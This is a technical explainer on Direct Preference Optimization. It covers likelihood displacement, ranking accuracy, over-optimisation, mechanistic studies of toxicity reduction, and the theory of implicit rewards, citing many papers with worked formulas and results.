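DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' log-ratios, so it can fall even when both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability shrinks by a larger factor. For example, the reference model might give the preferred answer a probability of 0.2, the rejected answer 0.3, and all other answers together 0.5. If training changes these to 0.1, 0.01 and 0.89, the loss falls even though the preferred answer is half as likely as before.

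The preferred answer's log-ratio is now $\log(0.1/0.2)=-0.693$ and the rejected answer's is $\log(0.01/0.3)=-3.401$. The gap between them has grown from 0 to 2.708, which lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.065, even though the model now writes the preferred answer half as often as before. 89% of the time, it writes an answer that isn't in the preference data.

### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named this effect likelihood displacement. It occurs when training lowers the loss but also makes the preferred answers in the dataset less likely on average. The paper calls it benign if the probability moves to answers that are about as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

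Earlier researchers had attributed the drop in the preferred response's probability to limited model capacity, long answers, multiple training examples or the SFT stage. Razin and colleagues showed that it occurs without any of these. In their simplest experiment, a prompt presents a statement and the model replies with one token to say whether it agrees. They trained models with 1, 2 and 8 billion parameters on one such prompt, with one preferred and one rejected token. The preferred token's probability dropped by between 0.21 and 0.96.

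When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of that probability moved to harmless variants such as a lower-case "yes". When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose. These are the largest drops during training, averaged over ten runs. Skipping SFT or replacing DPO with IPO gave similar results.

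To choose a token, a language model computes an internal state $h$ and scores each token $z$ by the dot product of $h$ and the token's vector $W_z$. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities. To increase the score of "No" relative to "Never", gradient descent moves $h$ in the direction $W_{\text{No}}-W_{\text{Never}}$. This raises the score of every token whose vector has a positive dot product with that direction, but "No" may not be one of those tokens.

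In a simplified example, the token vectors lie on a line, with "Never" at −3, "No" at −2 and "Yes" at 2. The direction from "Never" to "No" is +1, and a small step in that direction changes the three scores in proportion to −3, −2 and 2. "No" gains on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains far more. Real token vectors have thousands of dimensions. They also change during training, which tends to raise the preferred token's score, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

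Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token answers, the preferred token's log-probability changes more negatively the larger this quantity is:

$$\langle W_{w},W_{l}\rangle+\sum_{z\neq w,l}\pi_\theta(z)\,\langle W_z,\,W_{w}-W_{l}\rangle$$

Here $w$ and $l$ are the preferred and rejected tokens, and angle brackets denote a dot product. The first term is large when the two tokens have similar vectors. The second is large when other likely tokens have vectors that point in the direction of the update.

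Longer answers add a dependence on the internal states at each position. Let $H_w$ be the sum of these states over the preferred answer and $H_l$ the sum over the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

A high score means that the model represents the two answers similarly, so lowering the probability of one tends to lower the other's too. To test the score, Razin and colleagues sorted a public preference dataset by it, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. Preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and in groups with low scores they became more likely. A measure of how much the two answers differed in wording did not predict displacement.

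### When displacement undoes safety training

The same team then trained two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge model marked refusals as better. But after training, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on test prompts.

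The models already refused most of these requests, so both answers were refusals for more than 70% of them. DPO had to make one refusal less likely than the other, and some of the probability shifted to compliance, much as it had shifted from "No" to "Yes". The model being trained had written these answers itself (on-policy data), so using a model's own answers does not prevent the problem.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates. This filter worked only when it discarded at least about 85% of the pairs. Adding an SFT loss on the preferred answers also prevented the drop, but it raised refusal rates less than the filter did.

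### How much displacement matters

A fall in the preferred answer's probability is not always a failure. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give a reason to expect it in ordinary training. The reference model has usually gone through SFT on the preferred answers. If it reproduces their distribution well, averaging over them is roughly the same as averaging over the reference model's own answers:

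$$\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}\right]\approx-\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big]$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so the average log-ratio cannot rise above zero. Any change from the reference model therefore makes the preferred answers less likely on average, even if it improves the model. In their summarisation experiments, quality first rose as these likelihoods fell, then declined. Razin and colleagues likewise suspect that displacement is often benign in general instruction following, where DPO has a good record.

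*Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) offers a different account of the cause. It divides the new policy's probability for each answer by the reference model's, then rescales the ratios to add up to 1. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, the result is 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. The paper treats this distribution as what the policy learned from the preferences. Training sharpens the policy if the distribution is concentrated on a few answers and smooths it if the distribution is spread over many, in which case the preferred answers lose probability to others.

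In experiments on instruction-following data, the distribution was typically spread out. Learning a spread-out distribution seemed to help with open-ended instructions, while a concentrated one suited factual questions better. On this account, displacement can be a sign that the model is learning a broad preference that many answers satisfy. This is compatible with the geometric explanation, which concerns how a gradient step moves probability, but it suggests that always preventing displacement could make some models worse.

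Papers from 2026 still disagree about the source of the problem. *Suan* (2026) attributes it to the gradient form that DPO shares with most related losses. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) argues that the implicit reward is not normalised, so the loss cannot fully account for answers outside the data. It finds that the damage is concentrated on a few low-likelihood outlier tokens.

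*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) studies the penalty for moving away from the reference model, which can be written as an average of some function $f(t)$, where $t$ is the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. The paper proves that a penalty can resist displacement only if $f$ is smallest at a ratio of 1 or more, though meeting this condition does not guarantee that it will. Standard DPO fails the condition because its KL penalty uses $f(t)=t\log t$, which is smallest at $1/e$, or about 0.37. A replacement loss called SquaredPO reduced displacement and degraded less during long training, but the main tests used only one model and one dataset.

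Simpler remedies leave the loss mostly unchanged. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) lists several, including a longer SFT stage before DPO and DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty to stop the preferred answer from becoming less likely. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues for keeping the pairs that cause trouble, and its method, MixDPO, organises training by difficulty. With Llama-3-8B and the UltraFeedback preference dataset, MixDPO outperformed both DPO-Positive and DPO with an added SFT term. Difficult pairs therefore seem worth learning from, at least for general chat. They may still be unsafe to keep in refusal training, where Razin and colleagues saw the largest harm.

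Researchers also use the term "displacement" loosely. In *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, DPO first raised the implicit reward of preferred answers and then lowered it to about +2, while the reward of rejected answers fell to −25. A reward of +2 means the preferred answers were still more likely than under the reference model, so no displacement had occurred by Razin's definition. About nine-tenths of the gap between the two rewards came from making rejected answers less likely.

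### Why DPO rarely reverses a wrong ranking

If training mostly suppresses rejected answers, one might expect it to leave the preferred answer more probable than the rejected one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measures how often this happens using ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer the higher probability. This differs from the accuracy of the implicit reward, which compares only how much training changed each answer's probability.

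The table shows some of their results for two families of 7-billion-parameter models. HH-RLHF contains human judgements of chatbot answers, and Synthetic Instruct contains pairs of model-written answers. "Whole" compares the probabilities of complete answers. "Per token" averages over tokens, as SimPO does.

| Model | HH-RLHF, whole | HH-RLHF, per token | Synthetic, whole | Synthetic, per token |
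|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, pretrained | 46.3% | 52.1% | 77.9% | 93.6% |
| Tulu 2 (Llama 2 after SFT) | 46.7% | 51.8% | 77.8% | 94.3% |
| Tulu 2 after DPO | 46.1% | 51.4% | 77.7% | 94.4% |
| Mistral, pretrained | 45.8% | 52.9% | 77.4% | 93.5% |
| Zephyr (Mistral after SFT) | 46.2% | 49.5% | 78.9% | 94.3% |
| Zephyr after DPO | 46.5% | 50.9% | 79.6% | 95.1% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 pairs, so differences of a point or two mean little. Neither SFT nor DPO changed accuracy much on either dataset. Accuracy depended far more on the dataset. Before any tuning, the pretrained models scored close to chance on the human judgements and above 93% per token on the synthetic pairs.

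These models may not have trained on the pairs in the table, so Chen and colleagues also ran DPO on HH-RLHF and measured accuracy on the training data. They used GPT-2, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, and Llama 2. They evaluated the Pythia run at the point where the loss on held-out data was lowest, since further training would overfit. By then, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly, and had mostly widened the gap between responses in pairs that were already ranked correctly.

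The loss itself explains much of this. Let $c=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}$, which is positive when the reference model favours the rejected answer. Chen and colleagues prove that the trained model ranks the pair correctly exactly when

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w,y_l)\le-\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

In the example at the start of this section, $c=\log(0.3/0.2)=0.405$, so the loss has to fall below 0.511 for the ranking to reverse. It fell to 0.065, and the ranking reversed. The threshold can be much lower for long answers. If two answers have 200 tokens each and the reference model's log-probability is on average 0.25 per token higher for the rejected one, $c$ is 50. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss on that pair has to fall below 0.0067, so it can fall most of the way from its starting value of 0.693 without changing the ranking.

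The gradient's weight on such a pair also shrinks during training, from one half at the start to about 0.007 at the point where the ranking reverses.

The ideal policy would do much better. For a pair in which a share $\alpha$ of people prefer $y_w$, Chen and colleagues show that perfect training gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi^*(y_l)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

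With $\beta=0.1$, even a 60% majority multiplies the ratio by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. On a dataset with several human votes per pair, the calculated median whole-answer accuracy of perfectly trained Tulu and Zephyr models was 99% across a range of $\beta$ values. Both models actually scored 42%. The Llama 2 chat model, tuned with RLHF, scored 40%.

A model can have low ranking accuracy and still be good, because a chatbot never has to choose between two given answers from a dataset. Chen and colleagues explicitly don't use ranking accuracy to measure quality. When they tracked a Pythia model through DPO training, its ranking accuracy and the quality of its own answers, as judged by GPT-4, both rose at first. Later, quality fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. They suspect that pushing the probabilities of the two answers in each pair further apart eventually damages the writing ability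 the model gained in pretraining.

### Over-optimisation and longer answers

In RLHF, over-optimisation means that the language model exploits the reward model's errors. DPO has no separate reward model, but models trained with it deteriorate in a similar way. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of beta. GPT-4 judged whether each summary was better than the one in the dataset.

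As models moved away from the reference model, they first won more comparisons and then fewer. With a weak penalty, the 6.9-billion-parameter models were often at their best after only a quarter of the data, so the decline began before they had seen every pair once. IPO was less prone to the decline than DPO, as its fixed target for the gap would suggest, and larger models were less prone to it than smaller ones.

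The win rates followed a formula that earlier researchers had fitted to over-optimisation in RLHF:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}]}$$

where the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the setting. Quality peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and falls beyond it. This curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well. The evidence for a peak is therefore much better than the evidence for this particular curve.

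Engineers cannot easily find the peak in win rate from the usual training statistics. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs was clearly related to the win rate, so someone has to generate answers and judge them to find the peak.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss function, which allows probability to move to answers outside the data. They trained a small network on a toy task with three possible actions at each step, using a single preference between two sequences of actions. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, while both sequences in the pair became less likely. Likelihood displacement and over-optimisation can thus have the same cause, because quality falls if the displaced probability goes to bad answers.

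Length is one of the features that DPO exaggerates. Human datasets often favour longer answers, and earlier experiments by Park and colleagues found that DPO models' answers kept getting longer after their quality stopped improving. In the 2024 study, length alone explained more of the variation in implicit reward in smaller models and in models held closer to the reference model. The researchers hypothesise that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to depart from the reference model, relies on the simplest feature that separates good answers from bad.

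Correcting for length improved win rates when the judge took length into account, but it did not prevent over-optimisation. Performance still peaked and then fell, and the correction may have made the decline worse. Length also complicates the filter against displacement. Pairs with low CHES scores tend to have longer preferred answers, so filtering by the raw score would teach a model to write longer answers. Razin and colleagues therefore adjusted their filter.

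### Toxicity before and after DPO

Probabilities show what a model has become more or less likely to write, but not whether it has lost the ability to write the text that became less likely. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) investigates this question by examining the internals of two pretrained models, GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) and Llama 2 7B.

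The method relies on multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which alternate with attention layers in a language model. An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state, scaled by how strongly the neuron responds to the current text. Some of these vectors make particular kinds of words more likely.

To find the vectors related to toxic language, the researchers trained a linear classifier, or probe, on the model's internal states for about 560,000 online comments labelled as toxic or not. The probe classified held-out comments with 94% accuracy. The researchers then picked the 128 MLP vectors whose directions were closest to the probe's. Many of these vectors promoted insults and swear words.

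Next they made 24,576 pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences, one ordinary and one steered towards toxicity, and trained the models with DPO to prefer the ordinary ones. On 1,199 prompts designed to provoke toxic text, GPT-2's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208 and Llama 2's from 0.359 to 0.138. Both models became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

DPO hardly changed the toxic vectors. Every set of weights in the trained models had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, where 1 means the same direction. But training did change how strongly the toxic neurons responded. In GPT-2, many tiny weight changes in earlier layers added up to a consistent shift that moved the internal state out of the region where those neurons respond. In Llama 2, whose MLP layers contain gates, the gates let less of the toxic vectors through. Lee and colleagues conclude that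 DPO bypasses the capacity for toxic text rather than removing it. The suppressed behaviour can remain recoverable.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, agree that the capacity survives but dispute the role of the toxic neurons. They studied GPT-2 medium again, along with Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B. In each pretrained model, they set the responses of the 256 most toxic neurons to their values after DPO. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. It should have reproduced most of the effect if DPO worked mainly by quieting these neurons.

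The rest of the effect came from small shifts in neurons throughout the network. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved the internal state away from toxicity after DPO, and the others moved it towards toxicity. The net reduction was the difference between the two. When Yang and colleagues copied over only the shifts away from toxicity, toxicity fell further than under DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral, and nearly as far in the other two models.

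This is good evidence against a handful of neurons being the main explanation, particularly for newer models. It is weaker evidence against Lee's broader account, in which distributed weight changes shift the internal state. Both teams suggest that the penalty for moving away from the reference model keeps the changes small and spread out. This remains a hypothesis because DPO's low learning rates could also leave the weights nearly unchanged, and neither team separated the two causes.

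### Whether DPO is a single shift

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim in *D-STEER* that DPO amounts to adding nearly the same vector to the model's internal state, whatever the prompt. They trained Llama 2 7B on two general preference datasets with $\beta=1$. For each held-out prompt, they subtracted the original model's final-layer state from the DPO model's, then averaged these differences to get one steering vector. Most of the individual differences had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 with the average.

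They also arranged the differences in a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how much of the variation lies along each independent direction. The second value was less than a tenth of the first, so the matrix was close to rank one. This result overlaps with the previous one, because differences that nearly all point the same way must produce one dominant singular value. To test causation, the researchers added a preference vector to the original model's states. Moderate amounts raised its alignment scores and reduced toxicity, while larger amounts made its answers drift from the question.

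The theory behind the claim is weaker than the measurements. Its derivation treats an answer as a single token, so the gradient points from the rejected token's vector to the preferred token's. A real answer has many tokens, each with its own context, and different preference pairs give different directions. The main measurement also uses only one hidden state per prompt, so it may miss changes that appear only while the model generates the answer.

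Raina and colleagues conclude that DPO teaches models to behave as if they held certain values without believing in them. Their experiments measure internal states and outputs, but it is unclear what result would have counted as belief. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that much of DPO's effect on a model's final-layer state lies along one direction.

That reading is compatible with the finding by Yang and colleagues of changes throughout the network, since many small weight changes can add up to a shift in one direction. Lee and colleagues saw such a shift in GPT-2. The studies differ more on where the shift arises. Raina and colleagues place it mainly in layers 22 to 30, while Lee and colleagues trace it to many earlier layers. One direction may also be too few, because when Yang and colleagues represented toxicity in GPT-2 with three directions, many neurons increased it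 along one and reduced it along another.

The toxicity experiments also show that the pretrained models already represented the distinction that the preference pairs were meant to teach. Yang and colleagues built a toxicity direction from the models' own vectors for five offensive words and five friendly ones, such as "thanks" and "peace". They then changed the responses of 60% of the neurons by 1% each, away from that direction. Without any training or preference pairs, this reduced toxicity more than DPO did in Gemma and Mistral, and nearly as much in the other two models. However, the edited models reproduced Wikipedia text less accurately, and the researchers still had to choose the words and decide which side was better.

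In interpretability work from 2026, the company Goodfire identified internal features that a DPO dataset favours and found that they correlated with how the model's behaviour changed after training. It also found that a carefully curated dataset had made models comply more often with harmful requests. In Razin's experiment, however, refusals declined even though the labels favoured them. A drop in refusals after DPO can therefore come from the preferences in the data or from displaced probability moving to other responses, and inspecting the labels would reveal only the first cause.

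## What the DPO theorem says about pretrained models

The DPO paper supports its subtitle with a theorem about which rewards a policy can express. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, for any reward that might explain people's choices, some policy has an implicit reward that predicts the same choices. The theorem assumes very little about the reference model and holds regardless of how that model was trained, so it can't show that pretraining puts human preferences into a model, although other evidence might.

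### Equivalent rewards

Two reward functions $r$ and $r'$ are equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+f(x)$$

For example, a reward that scores two answers to the same prompt at 1 and 3 is equivalent to one that scores them at 11 and 13. The shift can differ between prompts, but it has to be the same for all answers to one prompt.

Rafailov and colleagues prove two lemmas about such rewards.

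1. Equivalent rewards predict the same choices, because $f(x)$ cancels in the Bradley-Terry model.
2. Equivalent rewards have the same best policy under RLHF's objective. Adding $f(x)$ multiplies $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ by the same factor, $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$, for every answer. It also multiplies their total $Z(x)$ by that factor, so the probabilities stay the same.

No amount of preference data can therefore single out one reward from a class of equivalent ones, but training only needs to find a reward in the right class.

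### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that $\beta>0$ and that the reference model gives every answer to every prompt a probability above zero. Then every class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one reward of the form

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is some policy.

To find it, take any reward $r$ in the class and let $\pi_r$ be its best policy. The formula that DPO uses to solve for the reward gives

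$$r(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The left side differs from $r$ only by a function of the prompt, so it belongs to the same class. The right side has the required form.

The class contains no other reward of this form. If policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ gave two rewards that differed by $f(x)$, then $\pi'(y\mid x)$ would equal $\pi(y\mid x)\exp(f(x)/\beta)$ for every answer $y$. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the factor must be 1 and $f(x)$ must be zero.

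DPO therefore loses nothing, in principle, by considering only rewards of this form. The form also has a practical advantage. Rafailov and colleagues argue that PPO's updates can be very noisy unless one subtracts something like $\beta\log Z(x)$ from the reward. PPO users estimate this quantity with a critic or with the score of a human-written answer, whereas DPO's implicit reward already includes the subtraction.

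### What a real network can represent

The policy in the theorem can assign any probabilities to answers, but a network with 7 billion parameters can't set the probabilities of $10^{470}$ possible answers independently, so changing one answer's probability also changes others'. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO can go wrong when the network can't represent the true reward. DPO then settles on the closest reward the network can represent, and which reward is closest depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data.

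Their counterexample has three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a model with a single parameter $\theta$. The answers' probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, and training starts at $\theta=0$, where all three are equally likely. Suppose nearly all comparisons are between the first answer and the third. People usually prefer the first, so DPO raises $\theta$. But this also makes the second answer, which is the best of the three, less likely.

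With $\beta=10$, $\theta$ ends up close to 0.1. The best answer's probability falls from 0.333 to 0.301, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.968. Unlimited data of the same kind would not help. RLHF with an accurate reward model would lower $\theta$ instead, because its objective averages the reward over all the answers the policy might generate.

A one-parameter model is an extreme case, and the analysis assumes a large $\beta$, but the example still shows that the theorem applies exactly only to an ideal policy. Experiments are needed to determine how closely a real network can approach the true reward.

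### The reward of a single token

DPO's derivation treats an answer as a single choice, but a language model writes an answer one token at a time. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) rederives DPO at the token level. As in the description of PPO, $s_t$ is the prompt plus the answer so far, and $a_t$ is the next token.

Reinforcement learning uses a Q-function, $Q(s_t,a_t)$, for the total future reward from choosing $a_t$ and then continuing in the best way. Here the total also takes the KL penalty into account. For the best policy,

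$$\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)=\exp\left(\frac{Q^*(s_t,a_t)-V^*(s_t)}{\beta}\right),\qquad V^*(s_t)=\beta\log\sum_{a}\exp\left(\frac{Q^*(s_t,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $V^*(s_t)$ is the value of the text so far. This is a softmax, the same function that a language model uses to turn its raw token scores, or logits, into probabilities. We can therefore multiply any language model's logits by $\beta$ and read the result as a Q-function. Every language model is in this sense already optimal for some reward.

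The implicit reward of a single token then works out as

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)$$

DPO's implicit reward for a token is the token's own reward plus the change in value the token causes. When we add this up over a whole answer, the intermediate values cancel and the value at the end is zero, which leaves the answer's total reward minus the value of the prompt. Both answers in a pair have the same prompt, so the prompt's value cancels when we compare them, just as $Z(x)$ did. The representation theorem thus extends to rewards for individual tokens.

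Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues illustrate this with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model they had trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the position from "entry level" to "management". The implicit reward singled out the altered tokens, although the training labels had only compared whole summaries. This is a promising sign that DPO can locate errors, but it rests on a few examples that the researchers inspected by eye.

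The theorem also describes a model after DPO training. Before that training, the logits are optimal for *some* reward, but according to the paper this reward "may not be smooth or well-behaved". The paper then describes tuning the model on preference pairs so that the reward matches human preferences.

### Before training, every answer scores zero

Before DPO training, the policy is identical to the reference model, so its implicit reward can't rank any answers. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues call these initial rewards "trivially zero", and Gopalan and colleagues note that they are zero by definition. Each answer in a pair therefore has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred, whether the pretrained model is GPT-2 or a much stronger one.

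The labels determine which way the rewards move. All pairs have equal weight at the start, so swapping the preferred and rejected answers throughout the dataset would exactly reverse the first gradient step. The loss has the same form whichever answer is labelled as preferred. The sign error in Ziegler and colleagues' code had a similar effect in RLHF, training a pretrained model to write the text that labellers rated lowest.

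A model might still learn the real labels faster than the reversed ones, or generalise better from them. Either result would be good evidence that pretraining had prepared it for human preferences. But this would have to be tested by experiment, because the theorem doesn't cover how fast a network learns.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, offer a helpful way to separate the two contributions. Bayesian inference starts from a prior distribution and updates it on evidence. The formula for RLHF's best policy has the same structure:

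$$\underbrace{\pi^*(y\mid x)}_{\text{posterior}}\;\propto\;\underbrace{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}_{\text{prior}}\;\times\;\underbrace{\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}_{\text{evidence}}$$

On this view, the reference model supplies the prior, and the reward, learned from the labels, supplies the evidence. Pretraining can matter a great deal because a strong prior can outweigh weak evidence. If a pretrained model already favours the answers people like, that preference is part of the prior. DPO's implicit reward divides the prior out, so it does not measure preferences learned in pretraining.

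### The theorem holds for a model trained on random text

The theorem's only condition on the reference model is that it gives every answer a nonzero probability. A softmax over finite logits guarantees this, so even a network with random weights meets the condition.

A reference model trained on random strings of tokens would make all answers of the same length equally likely. In the three-answer example, it would give each answer a probability of one third. The best policy for rewards of 0, 1 and 2 would then have probabilities of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665, and the log-ratios would still be 1 apart, as the rewards are. So a model that has learned nothing about people or language can serve as the reference for any reward.

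In practice, DPO would fail badly with such a model, which would have to learn the language itself from a few thousand comparisons. Pretraining makes it possible to learn a reward from so little data and apply it to new prompts, which is quite possibly why preference tuning works at all. The theorem, however, only establishes that a suitable policy exists, which is true with or without pretraining.

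### Any two models define a reward

The formula for the implicit reward also doesn't require preference training. For any two language models $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, if $\pi_1$ is the reference model, then $\pi_2$ is the best policy for the reward $\beta\log(\pi_2/\pi_1)$. This holds even if $\pi_2$ wasn't trained from $\pi_1$ and no one likes its output.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used this fact in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* to compare two chat models, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. They calculated the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the token "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" scored second from last, just ahead of a formatting symbol. If Llama is the reference model instead, every sign flips and "Love" scores far above "Freedom". Because the scores measure a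 difference between two models, we can't use them to determine which answer people prefer.

Christian and colleagues also had to modify the score to get a sensible ranking. The raw log-ratio compares two probabilities, and it can be enormous for junk tokens that neither model would write because both probabilities are tiny. They therefore multiplied each token's log-ratio by the average of its probabilities under the two models. Without such a correction, an answer that nobody would want may have a high implicit reward.

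The same fact has a practical use. Most of the inventors of DPO took part in Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues' *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023), which combines the pretraining of one model with the tuning of another. To imitate a tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, for example, one computes

$$\log\pi_{\text{70B, base}}+\big(\log\pi_{\text{7B, chat}}-\log\pi_{\text{7B, base}}\big)$$

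for each possible next token and converts the results to probabilities. The term in brackets is an implicit reward with $\beta=1$. It records what tuning changed in the small model, whatever the tuning method was. Some of the models in the experiments had never been through preference training, such as Vicuna, which learned by imitating ChatGPT conversations.

Suppose a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small chat model replies with a place but hasn't learned the right city. The large pretrained model has learned the facts but may reply with his year of birth. Combining the two models gives the right city.

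According to GPT-4's ratings, using a larger pretrained model mainly made answers more factual, while using the tuning changes from a larger model mainly made them more helpful. Adding a large pretrained model to a small tuned one gave nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy that a large tuned model would give.

This fits the idea that knowledge comes from pretraining and helpful behaviour from tuning, but the two aren't cleanly separated. The changes from a larger model come from tuning a larger pretrained model, whose pretraining may account for some of their helpfulness.

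### Four claims about what a language model already contains

People who say that a language model is secretly a reward model, or that it already knows what humans prefer, may mean any of these:

1. A language model can represent any reward.
2. A pretrained model's own probabilities already rank answers as people do.
3. A pretrained model holds concepts such as helpfulness, and little or no labelling is needed to bring them out.
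4. A pretrained model carries value leanings of its own, and these survive tuning.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that a language model can represent any reward. The relevant evidence is mathematical arguments and tests of how closely real networks fit the rewards they are supposed to learn.

The DPO paper's introduction also makes a narrower claim about pretraining. It describes preference tuning as selecting desired behaviour from a model's "very wide knowledge and abilities". This claim is about abilities, as is the paper's example of the coding assistant. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that even this idea, of tuning as a filter on existing knowledge, had "not been extensively tested".

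Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, go much further. They hold that a powerful general-purpose reward model is "already latently present" in any language model trained by next-token prediction, and they compute a score from its logits, the endogenous reward. *IPO* (2025), whose subtitle is "Your Language Model is Secretly a Preference Classifier", likewise takes preference signals from the likelihoods of base and tuned models. (It has no connection with Azar and colleagues' loss of the same name.)

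Li and colleagues don't base their argument on the DPO theorem. They call their approach fundamentally different because DPO's implicit reward still depends on preference pairs. Their score doesn't involve dividing by a reference model's probabilities, so it isn't zero before preference training. But it is high for any text to which the model assigns high probability, so a model trained on spam would give spam a high score. Whether people prefer the likely answers depends on the training text.

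One can test this by measuring an untuned model's ranking accuracy on pairs that people have judged. A chat model is unsuitable because its tuning may have taught it the preferences in question. Chen and colleagues found low accuracy on human judgements, which suggests that raw probabilities may be a poor guide to human preferences. However, an answer's probability also depends on its length and on how common its wording is, so a model could fail this test and still recognise the better answer when asked.

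The claim about concepts therefore needs its own test. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) argue that pretrained models already have rich representations of truthfulness and helpfulness, so developers shouldn't need to teach them much about either. A model can have such a concept without acting on it, as the toxicity experiments with GPT-2 showed.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) likewise points to evidence that pretrained models already have much of the competence that tuning seems to add. For example, pretrained models solve as many problems as tuned ones, or more, when both are allowed many attempts at each problem. But a problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, and an outside checker identifies the successful one. The result therefore shows that pretrained models can produce good answers, but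 not whether they can tell which answers are good.

Better evidence would come from having a pretrained model label the pairs without human labels, then comparing the result with training on human labels. The test also needs a control, a preference the model can't guess. Wen and colleagues used an arbitrary liking for poems that mention the sun, and their method did no better than chance. Even when the method succeeds, people still have to name the quality they care about in the question they put to the model, because a model that understands both helpfulness and cruelty needs to be told which to aim for.

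The claim about value leanings comes from Christian and colleagues, who conclude that reward models "are not a blank slate". One can test it by training reward models from different pretrained models on the same preference pairs with the same settings, and checking whether their scores still differ in the same way as the pretrained models did. The amount of data matters because a leaning is much less worrying if it disappears after enough comparisons.

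DPO can easily preserve such leanings. If the preference pairs give no reason to score "Freedom" above "Love" or the reverse, the two have equal rewards, and the best policy keeps the reference model's ratio between their probabilities. Li and colleagues acknowledge a related risk in their method, which could amplify a pretrained model's biases by rewarding the model for following them.

Persistent leanings would also make the phrase "human preferences" harder to defend. If two pretrained models rank freedom and love differently, they can't both have learned the same human ranking, and someone has to decide which model's ranking, if either, is right.

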